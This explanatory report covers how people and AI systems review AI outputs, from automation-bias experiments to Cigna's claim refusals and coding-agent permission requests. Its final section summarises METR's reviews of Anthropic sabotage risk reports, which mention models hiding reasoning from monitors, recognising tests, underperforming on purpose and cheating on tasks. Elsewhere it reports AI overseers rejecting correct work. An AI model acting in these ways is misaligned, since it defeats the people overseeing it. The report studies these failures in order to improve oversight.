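If a reviewer can approve with one click but has to explain a rejection, the extra effort favours approval. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

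Requiring a reason for agreement would make approving take about as much effort as rejecting, but people may then reject more suggestions, whether right or wrong. An experiment that counts only corrections of wrong suggestions can't reveal that, so the case for requiring reasons is weaker than it seems. The kind of reason probably matters too. An employee can write "figures look consistent" without opening any documents, but she has to find the payslip to write down the monthly income it shows.

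*Trusting the Tool* cites research showing that AI explanations can increase people's over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Suppose the AI recommends refusing a loan because the applicant missed three payments in the past year. If the explanation gives the dates, the reviewer can check them against the bank statement in a minute and will catch the error if the AI misread the statement. If the explanation is a fluent paragraph about the applicant's overall financial profile, she has nothing specific to check and may only become more confident. *Trusting the Tool* also cites a study of office-type work in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a great deal, although they had learned the least.

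People also respond very differently to the same explanations. The sleep experts all had access to a transparent system. The typical expert moved about 46% of the way towards the AI's scoring, but individuals ranged from 10% to 78%. One of the most compliant experts accepted awakenings that the AI had wrongly marked. A few people can therefore be close to rubber-stamping even when the average result doesn't show it.

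### Stated error rates, accountability and training

A reviewer who is given an accurate error rate for the AI can decide how much checking is worthwhile. In Lijo's trials, a false error rate was enough to stop a language model from checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system among the possible remedies for automation bias, and adds that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape what they do later. A reviewer whose first 50 memos were all correct may pay little attention to a notice that 5% contain errors.

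An error rate stated for a whole batch does not identify the bad outputs. It can help a reviewer detect them if it makes her look harder, but otherwise it can only change how many outputs she rejects. The size and direction of the effect are hard to predict, because an older experiment by Madhavan and Wiegmann found that people penalised a machine more heavily than a human expert with the same error rate.

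Accountability has a similar weakness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the strength of automation bias appears to vary with accountability, and the Gujarat trial showed how much auditors improve when somebody checks their work. But those auditors could lose money for any inaccurate reading, whether too high or too low. If a company blames a reviewer for bad approvals but never for bad rejections, she can protect herself by rejecting anything doubtful.

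There is better evidence that experience helps. In the mammography study, very experienced readers were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the AI was wrong, and slightly more often when it was right. So they were better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, not just more suspicious of the AI. But they still misjudged more than half of the cases in which the AI was wrong.

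An employer may not be able to create this advantage with a training course. The cadets switched to wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, but they were not randomly assigned to military training. The academy selects its students, and they may have been better at the task or more stubborn to begin with. Stubborn reviewers would switch to wrong advice less often, but they would also benefit less from good advice.

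### Twenty minutes for 82 answers

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how experts act when their employer changes their job to overseeing an AI. They held four workshops with 12 people who had experience grading tests in computer science or psychology. An AI system had already graded 82 student answers, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its grades, which is less than 15 seconds per answer.

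Without being asked to, most participants started grading the answers again themselves and then comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon decided that they could not get through all the answers this way. One complained, "You still had to read everything". Several felt frustrated, bored or useless. One group said it had a duty to the students, since somebody had to be responsible for a grade and "we can't say it is the AI".

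Afterwards, the participants thought it would be better to check only a selection, such as answers with no marks or full marks, unusual answers, and students who might fail because of a grading mistake. This is sensible if the AI makes its worst mistakes there, but they had no information on where the system tended to go wrong. One participant said this made it hard to act as an overseer instead of a grader. A few random checks would at least have shown them whether errors were common elsewhere.

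Participants' feelings also influenced which errors they wanted to find. One concentrated on answers with full marks because that seemed efficient, but felt bad about taking points away from students. Another looked for students whom the AI had graded too harshly and enjoyed the task more. Graders like the second will raise marks that are too low without lowering those that are too high, so marks will rise overall, much as the car-loan formula became more lenient when people complained only about its refusals.

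When the groups designed their own interface, two left out the accept and reject buttons for individual answers so that overseers would not feel obliged to regrade each one. This makes the job more bearable and the record more accurate, because overseers don't record approval of answers they haven't read. But any answer they don't open is then accepted by default.

The workshops produced discussion and sketches, not detection rates, so they cannot show how much a longer deadline would have helped. They do suggest that a short deadline changes the task, because a person with 15 seconds per answer can choose which answers to read but can't review them all.

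Requiring users to confirm an AI system's output does not guarantee that they check it. Islam and colleagues had 63 people spend about 15 minutes with an AI system for writing literature reviews, which would not continue until the user had confirmed each draft. Afterwards, 35% expressed high trust in the AI's summaries without further human checking. Those who expected the system to save more time tended to trust it more, although the correlation was modest (0.30). This was a survey of attitudes, so some of the people who said they trusted the summaries may still have read them carefully.

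### Human checkpoints in AI-run social science

Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, tested human checkpoints on much longer tasks. A team of AI agents, all based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, carried out social science studies from the research question to the draft paper. In one version, the AI did everything. In the other, fixed code processed the data and calculated the statistics, and a human researcher had to approve the question, then the method for establishing cause and effect, and finally publication. The researcher made the first two decisions before seeing the results.

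Three experts assessed 200 studies. They found a critical failure in 72% of those the AI produced alone and in 16% of those produced with fixed code and human checkpoints. The difference was largest for population registers from China's Qing dynasty, which were probably rare in the AI's training data. For those registers, 88% of the studies the AI produced alone had a critical failure, compared with 16% of those produced with fixed code and checkpoints.

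This comparison changes two things at once, so it does not reveal what the people contributed. A smaller trial of 80 studies separated them.

| Share of studies with a critical failure | Human checkpoints | No human checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code handles the data | 20% | 35% |
| AI-written code handles the data | 45% | 70% |

Each cell contains only 20 studies. With checkpoints, 13 of 40 studies failed, compared with 21 of 40 without them. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten if the checkpoints had no effect. Human involvement plausibly helped, but that is unproven, and fixed code seems to have helped at least as much.

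The scoring also favours the checkpoints. If the human researcher refused to approve a flawed study, Zhu and colleagues counted the refusal as a success, since nothing unreliable would be published. That is a reasonable way to measure whether bad work is published, but a researcher who refused every study would have had a failure rate of zero. In the main trial, the experts judged that 35% of the studies with checkpoints lacked a credible method, yet only 16% counted as failures, so refusals probably account for much of the difference. Without knowing how many sound studies the researcher refused, we can't tell whether the checkpoints improved detection or only increased rejections. The experts were not supposed to know which version they were assessing, but a record that ended in a human refusal could only have come from the version with checkpoints.

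A good checkpoint can stop a flawed study, as one refusal shows. The AI had proposed to estimate how a rural health insurance scheme in China affected inflammation, a sign of poor health, by comparing rural residents with city residents. This works only if the two groups were following parallel trends before the scheme began, and the fixed code found that they clearly were not. The AI reviewers at first played the problem down and treated a restricted sample as a possible repair, but they took it more seriously in later rounds. The human researcher finally treated the flaw the code had found as a reason to stop, and refused to approve the study.

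### AI overseers that reject correct work

Many companies now have one AI system check another, partly because people can't keep up with the volume. The usual worry is that a confident account of the work will fool the checker. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Accuracy*, using five language models as overseers and no human reviewers.

In one of their 19 tasks, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets all three requirements or one that is too expensive. The overseer sees several customer reviews, including one that complains about an $80 meal for two, and must accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers varied only what accompanied the recommendation. Some had no explanation, and some had a procedural trace, which is the assistant's account of the steps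 it took. In the most elaborate trace, the assistant claimed to have re-examined the requirement that the bad recommendation violated.

The overseers rejected more than 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the trace, and in 98% of those cases they named the right problem. But they also rejected many good ones. When the reviews did not identify the restaurant they described, false alarms rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. The longer traces made the overseers more suspicious but not much better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, an ability measured by d′, which stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

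About 60% of the false alarms included the complaint that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review was about. Adding the restaurant's name to each review eliminated this complaint and greatly reduced the false alarms. In three of the five models, however, false alarms still rose with trace length.

| Correct recommendations rejected | No trace, unnamed reviews | Most elaborate trace, unnamed reviews | No trace, named reviews | Most elaborate trace, named reviews |
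|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

With the names in place, about half of the remaining false alarms occurred because no review confirmed that a restaurant met some requirement. A longer trace contains more claims to verify, so an overseer that treats unconfirmed claims as wrong will find more reasons to object. The other two overseers, both versions of Claude Opus, showed no clear increase.

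Qwen did worst with the second most elaborate trace and unnamed reviews. It rejected 98% of the good recommendations and nearly all of the bad ones, so its rejections were almost as uninformative as a rubber stamp's approvals. Its confidence scores didn't help identify the mistakes, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma was about 16 points less confident when it wrongly rejected, so a company could at least send its low-confidence verdicts to a person.

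Each false alarm sends correct work back to the people whose time the system was meant to save. Chen and colleagues calculated that if half of 1,000 recommendations are bad, a detailed trace prevents 7 misses but adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. Most real systems are wrong less than half the time. If only 2% of recommendations were bad, the same rates would prevent fewer than one miss per 1,000 recommendations and add about 206 false alarms, so a miss would have to be more than 700 times as harmful.

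The decisive evidence was always on the overseer's screen, so the experiment did not test whether a persuasive trace would keep overseers from finding a flaw they have to search for, which is the more worrying case.

### How these tasks differ from real approvals

Errors are much more common in these experiments than they usually are at work. The AI was wrong in 30% of the mammography cases, about a quarter of the *EduPanel* ratings and half of the restaurant recommendations. Someone who sees an error every few minutes stays alert and knows that checking is useful, but an employee who approves credit memos with a 2% defect rate may go a whole day without seeing an error. Chen and colleagues also told their overseers that the assistant was sometimes wrong, while many employees have heard mainly that the new system is excellent.

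Volunteers can reject an output without consequences for themselves, unlike JPMorgan's model reviewers. But they also have little to lose from a mistake, so a professional whose patient or customer would suffer may check more carefully. The detection rates measured in experiments could therefore be higher or lower than those in a real workplace. Differences between two versions of the same task are more likely to hold in a workplace, but even these may change when errors are rare and the work goes on for months.

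Researchers also need to know the right answer to count mistakes, so they choose tasks that have one, such as identifying expensive restaurants. But approvals of advanced AI systems often depend on questions with no known right answer, such as whether people would learn anything useful from a proposed safety experiment.

### A second reviewer when nobody knows the answer

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Four of the ten scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Since nobody knows for certain which proposals are better, Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers who had not talked to each other preferred the same one.

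Before the discussions, the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. If there is a right answer and each of two independent judges finds it with probability q, they agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% then implies that each judge is right only about 62% of the time. A company that had one of these researchers check another's judgments would therefore learn very little about either of them.

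Talking to a second reviewer did not help in general. After the discussions, agreement with researchers from outside the pair was 49%. It rose only for judgements that a researcher held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and that rise could easily be chance, since there were only 76 comparisons before the discussions and 65 after. Measuring agreement with outsiders was a good choice, because two people who have just discussed something will probably agree more whether or not they are right.

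The researchers had 90 minutes for every 15 proposals, or six minutes each. One commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. More time might well have helped, although the extra hour of discussion for each group of proposals did not raise overall agreement.

To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that experienced researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. That figure describes how well people do on the clearest cases, not experts' accuracy on safety proposals in general.

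The best of the 19 AI models, Claude Fable 5, matched the chosen answers 60% of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing. A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, and if all 19 models guessed independently, the best would be expected to score about 60%. Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, and extra reasoning helped by a similar amount when it rated proposals one at a time. No other model that the researchers tested this way improved in both formats.

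The models also had biases that a company could check for before relying on a model as a reviewer. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

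*Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, published by the AI research institute Ai2 in October 2026, found that small changes to the test setup could produce very different verdicts on whether an idea was new.

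## Records of human approval in deployed AI systems

When companies use AI at work, their software usually records who approved what and when. Unlike experiments in which researchers plant errors, these records show how people review AI in their real jobs, often over months. But they rarely show which of the approved outputs were wrong.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica, a US investigative news outlet, reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in that period.

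Cigna's PxDx program, short for "procedure to diagnosis", was much simpler than modern AI. Cigna's staff had made a list of tests and treatments and the diagnoses for which the company would cover each one, and the program picked out claims that did not match the list. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

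Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, and the time records are strong evidence that this did not happen. Some claims may have taken longer than the average, but if batch signing took 0.2 seconds per claim, as the former doctor's description implies, only about 3% could have received even 30 seconds.

The time records do not show how many refusals were wrong. Somebody had decided in advance which diagnoses justified which tests, and a good list could have made most of the refusals correct. But the list was reliable only if the diagnosis on the claim form contained everything relevant. It did not for Nick van Terheyden, whose doctor ordered a $350 blood test for a suspected vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously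 documented deficiency, although he would normally need a test to document one. An outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test. One bad refusal is not enough to estimate an error rate, but a doctor could have estimated it by reading a few hundred randomly chosen files.

As with the underpriced audits in Gujarat, the budget is evidence of how much checking took place. Former executives said an ordinary refusal cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more refusals a year and save $2.4 million. At $200 each, ordinary reviews of those refusals would have cost about $3.6 million, so the change saved money only if nobody did those reviews.

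Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, disputed that doctors could reject claims without examining them, and said the reviews did not deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. It did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes a later company statement that only "a small subset of services" went through PxDx.

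### The lawsuit and the state laws

Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. The company told the court that the lawsuits rested on a "fundamental misunderstanding" of how PxDx worked, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. In March 2025 the judge dismissed part of the case. He let claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty continue because Cigna's own rules called for a human doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx was an "algorithm".

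Two of the six patients named in the case at the time of that ruling remained by August 2026. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) records that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. It proposed deadlines of 29 October for the patients' request to represent a wider class and March 2027 for the last reply. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for November 2027, so it had not yet decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

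Some state legislatures have acted before the courts have settled the issue. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary, and that person must consider the patient's own medical history. The law covers any software tool, whether or not it counts as AI. A 2025 Arizona law requires a medical director to review each such refusal individually and use independent medical judgement.

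A batch signature would break both laws, but an insurer could technically comply by making the doctor open each file and wait a minute before signing. A log could be used to prove that she never opened a file, but not that she read one she had opened.

### Coding agents and the 97% approval rate

A coding agent is an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Because a bad command can delete files or publish passwords, many agents show the user a permission request before they act. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests.

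That does not prove they aren't checking. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, and the earlier example of Ana and Ben showed how similar careful and careless reviewers can look. Anthropic therefore ran, in effect, a seeded-error test. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

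Paid testers let through 86.4% of dangerous commands, and ordinary users approved 97% of all commands. If users are about as good as the testers at spotting dangerous commands, their approval has little value, because a command they have approved is only about 11% less likely to be dangerous than one nobody has looked at. This figure is rough because the two rates come from different groups.

The automated check also stopped 137 of the 143 dangerous commands that people stopped. It stopped another 800 that people missed, and 110 got past both. Requiring human approval as well as the automated check would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

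Like the volunteers in other experiments, the testers had little to lose from a mistake, but they knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful. Detection fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who approve everything quickly may also get through more requests, which would make the later group worse from the start. The announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the automated check, so the comparison covers only misses. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since it says business users of auto mode produce about 25% more code changes.

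Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The safety systems may also flag auto-mode sessions in which a dangerous command was blocked, which would add harmless sessions to the total and lower auto mode's rate.

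The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task, so they evidently read some of what it asks them to approve. A plan is short, and the user knows what she wanted, whereas a permission request may be a cryptic command in the middle of a long job. But a user who rejects a plan may have changed her mind rather than found a flaw in it.

### How approval changes with experience

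Experienced users approve fewer individual actions because they more often let the agent proceed without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users.

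Someone who has stopped approving each step but watches the work and intervenes may be a better overseer than a beginner who clicks "yes" 80 times. A company that judged its staff only by their approval records would conclude the opposite. Comparing beginners with experienced users does not show that experience caused the change, because people who distrusted the agent may have given up long before their 750th session.

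Many users had already found ways to avoid permission requests. By June 2026, almost half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often have run with no check.

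Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team plans in August 2026 and announced in October that it would extend this default to most of its apps. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar mode, in which software approves certain kinds of request from its coding agent.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is more sensible than the 13.6% detection rate may suggest. Under the checking condition described earlier, people have more reason to check when requests are rare and more likely to be dangerous, and when mistakes would do more harm. They may still miss dangerous requests, and a company could use the same kind of seeded test to find out how well they do.

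### Twice the code and no more reversals

Programmers answer permission requests in seconds, but they also review finished work. A pull request is a proposed change to a company's code, which a colleague traditionally examines before the company merges it into the product. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had told the developers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged, and by April 2026 they had roughly done so.

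| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. Most of the additional pull requests were approved without comment or reviewed automatically. By these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

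Yet the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change, known as reverts, did not rise. This does not prove that the lighter review was adequate, because reverts would also stay flat if the reviews had never caught many defects. He and colleagues cite an older paper arguing that code review does not catch many. If that paper is right, halving the careful reviews would do little damage to the code, and the lack of damage would not show that the reviews were effective.

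Another possibility is that the code was sound, perhaps because the AI wrote it well or the automated reviewers caught its mistakes. Some evidence supports this, since in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. But bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

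Some defects may also not have been noticed yet. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on reviewing AI output, points out that an institution observes only the errors it detects. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 changes, 20 of them defective, and catch 60% of the defects. They find 12 and miss 8. If the volume doubles and the reviewers, with half as much time for each change, catch only 30%, they again find 12 but now miss 28, and their own records look no worse. Reverts depend on someone discovering the defect later, which also becomes less likely when fewer people have read the code.

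He and colleagues conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop, and they do not rule out hidden problems. The company could trace each serious failure to the change that caused it and check what kind of review that change had received. Reviewers presumably spend more time on changes that look risky, so the results would need careful interpretation. Having other engineers examine a random sample of changes approved without comment would give a clearer answer.

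### When two measures of review disagree

Other records from software development are hard to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares pull requests from five AI agents with human ones. The agents' work merged faster on average, which suggests lighter review, but for four of the five it also attracted more comments, which may mean reviewers looked more closely. This may be partly because programmers give some agents simpler tasks. He and colleagues found a different pattern at their company. AI-written changes there received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

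*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI heavily rather than how colleagues treat AI-written code. For people running fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before any of their pull requests showed traces of AI, to below 30%, so their work received less review to begin with.

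### What EU law asks of the person who approves

The EU's AI Act places its strictest general duties on "high-risk" systems, including those that rank job applicants. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. This requirement was due to apply to uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027.

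The EU's General Data Protection Regulation separately restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A company cannot avoid this restriction by adding token human review. Under guidelines that European regulators endorsed in 2018, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

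| Requirement | Could a rubber stamp satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do (Article 14) | Yes. She can pass a training course and then approve everything. |
| Remain aware of automation bias (Article 14) | Yes, if a warning on the screen counts as awareness. |
| Be able to interpret the output correctly (Article 14) | Yes. She can have the skill and not use it. |
| Be able to override the output or stop the system (Article 14) | Yes. The buttons can exist without anyone pressing them. |
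| Have authority and competence to change the decision (data protection) | Yes, for the same reason. |
| Consider all the relevant data (data protection) | No, but she can open every document without reading it. |
| Have an actual influence on the result (data protection) | No, but occasional random overrides would look like influence. |

Article 14 mostly describes what the overseer must be able to do. That is reasonable for a law about product design, since a developer cannot control how attentive its customers' employees are. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But an organisation could comply with every item in Article 14 and still have a reviewer who never disagrees with the system.

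Data protection law comes closer to covering what the reviewer did. Refusals signed in batches, like those at Cigna, would very probably count as solely automated decisions in Europe. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that even a credit score can be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so a loan officer's signature may not change how the law treats the decision.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed many of the limits on automated decisions, but it also defined a solely automated decision in statute as one with no "meaningful human involvement". The UK's data protection regulator has advised that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition matters because careful reviewers of an excellent system will also routinely agree with it.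 It puts the burden of proof on the company, which will need better evidence than an approval log.

Where a reviewer sits in the process can matter more than her power to overrule the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical system that reads applications, scores them and produces a shortlist, from which a recruiter makes the final decision. If 500 people apply and she sees 20, she can reject anyone the system wrongly favoured, but she never sees the good candidates among the other 480. Her override record could look excellent even if the system had screened out many of them. Someone would have to read a random sample of the applications the system rejected to find out what it had missed. The paper also warns that a company building on another firm's AI model may lack the technical details needed for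 meaningful oversight.

Naito makes a simpler objection, that Article 14 assumes reviewers have enough time. They can review every output properly only if the number of outputs multiplied by the minutes each one needs does not exceed the minutes available. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers once postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. The growth rate is an assumption. The argument applies where outsiders control the volume, as with patent applications, but an employer that generates its own AI outputs can produce fewer of them.

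### What each indicator needs beside it

| Indicator | What it can show alone | What it needs to count as evidence of real review |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | Almost nothing | The true defect rate and the results of seeded errors |
| Time per case | That a full check was impossible | A measured time for a careful check, and proof that the reviewer caught errors |
| Override rate | That the reviewer sometimes says no | An independent check of both the overrides and a random sample of approvals |
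| Later reversals | That some decisions were wrong | An estimate of how many wrong decisions nobody contests or notices |

Time per case is the most useful of the four for exposing a rubber stamp, because nobody can review a case in less than a certain time. It is much less useful for showing that a review was good, because a reviewer can leave a file open during lunch, and an experienced reviewer may need only half as long as a beginner.

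Review time is more convincing evidence when it can be connected to outcomes. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Promoted examiners searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid, even though their greater experience should have improved their decisions. Changes in review time, approval rate and quality together are far better evidence than a change in any one of them.

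A high override rate can be as misleading as a low one, because the reviewer may be replacing good outputs with bad guesses. A company that sets a target for overrides will probably meet it, but its decisions could be worse than if it had set no target.

Later reversals can miss most errors because few people appeal, though they seem the most objective record, since someone has looked again and changed the result. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal, and PBS News Hour reported that customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million refusals that US health insurers issued in 2021. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and 5% of refused patients appeal whether or not they have a good case. Even if every justified appeal succeeds, the insurer reverses only 50 refusals, or 0.5% of claims, when it wrongly refused 10%.

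The share of appeals that succeed, 50 of 500 or 10%, would be closer to the truth in this example. In practice it is likely to be too high, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. An insurer could avoid both errors by having an independent doctor examine a few hundred randomly chosen refusals, including those that patients did not contest.

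## Outside review of frontier AI developers' risk assessments

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, now publish reports arguing that their models are safe enough to use, and some let outsiders check the argument. This outside review is the closest AI counterpart to a bank's model validation, but it is mostly voluntary, and US bank regulators left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance. Much of the public record of these reviews comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports.

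### The 2025 pilot review

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic drafted a report on sabotage, which it defined as harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could do this, such as by poisoning the data used to train their successors, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks lasting more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

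METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the reviewers' access. Anthropic gave them the full risk report, including passages it planned to withhold from the public, an internal team's draft critique, and samples of test data. They could question staff in a shared chat channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

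METR also sent the company an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its verdict to depend on, including that nobody had observed the model deliberately underperforming in tests. METR asked the company to show its answers to employees and to let METR interview people who had not seen those answers. This is a good way to catch a false statement, but METR had conducted only one interview by the time it finished.

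The checklist still exposed a doubtful assumption. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitoring software checks this text for signs of bad intentions. If a developer penalises suspicious reasoning during training, the model may stop writing it down without behaving any better, which makes the monitors less reliable. When METR asked specifically about this kind of training pressure, Anthropic first answered that it had applied a negligible amount. METR asked for details, and when Anthropic looked again, it found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible. Anthropic then revised parts of its report.

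The conclusion about overall risk did not change, which is defensible because METR thought Opus 4 was too limited to do much damage even if its goals were worse than they looked. But the report did not make clear how much the conclusion depended on those limits. METR wanted Anthropic to identify the evidence that would have changed the conclusion if it had come out differently. That would show reviewers which assumptions to test.

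Other objections concerned what Anthropic's tests could detect. METR thought Opus 4 might act on bad goals, or recognise a test, without writing anything about it. Anthropic had also cited trials in which auditors found hidden flaws that researchers deliberately trained into a model. METR replied that finding such broad and easily triggered flaws was little evidence that auditors would find rare or subtle ones. METR considered running Anthropic's monitors on METR's own collection of bad behaviour, but dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the monitors were designed to detect different things.

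An earlier version of the review listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The final version listed 12, three of them significant. Some of the 12 were new, so at least 11 of the original issues were no longer listed. METR clearly influenced the text but had less influence over the models, which customers were already using.

### Sixteen employees and a follow-up

METR reached the same overall verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 but was more critical of the argument. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers were "uncertain" about the claim that this model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. They also had evidence from METR's own software tasks, where METR had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, though it had not checked both models in the same way.

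Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities. Three of them first said that the model could likely replace an entry-level researcher with three months of improvements to its tools, and two said it already could. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, which left no one who believed the model could replace such a researcher, even with those improvements.

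METR worried that the follow-up had pressured these employees. Even without pressure, questioning only those who gave the inconvenient answer can move the result in only one direction. METR mentions no follow-up with the other 11, some of whom might also have changed their minds. And even if the 16 were a random sample and none of them actually disagreed, about one in six employees overall could still disagree.

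METR asked for more information on over two dozen points, and removed two significant issues and six minor ones because of Anthropic's revisions. In one private answer, Anthropic disclosed that an experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated how well the model could carry out a suspicious task unnoticed. Although the mistake probably made the model look more dangerous than it was, the disclosure made METR slightly more inclined to expect uncaught mistakes elsewhere.

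METR acknowledged that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new display of ability. Part of the evidence that the release was safe therefore became available only after the release, so a reviewer who needed that evidence could not have finished the review beforehand.

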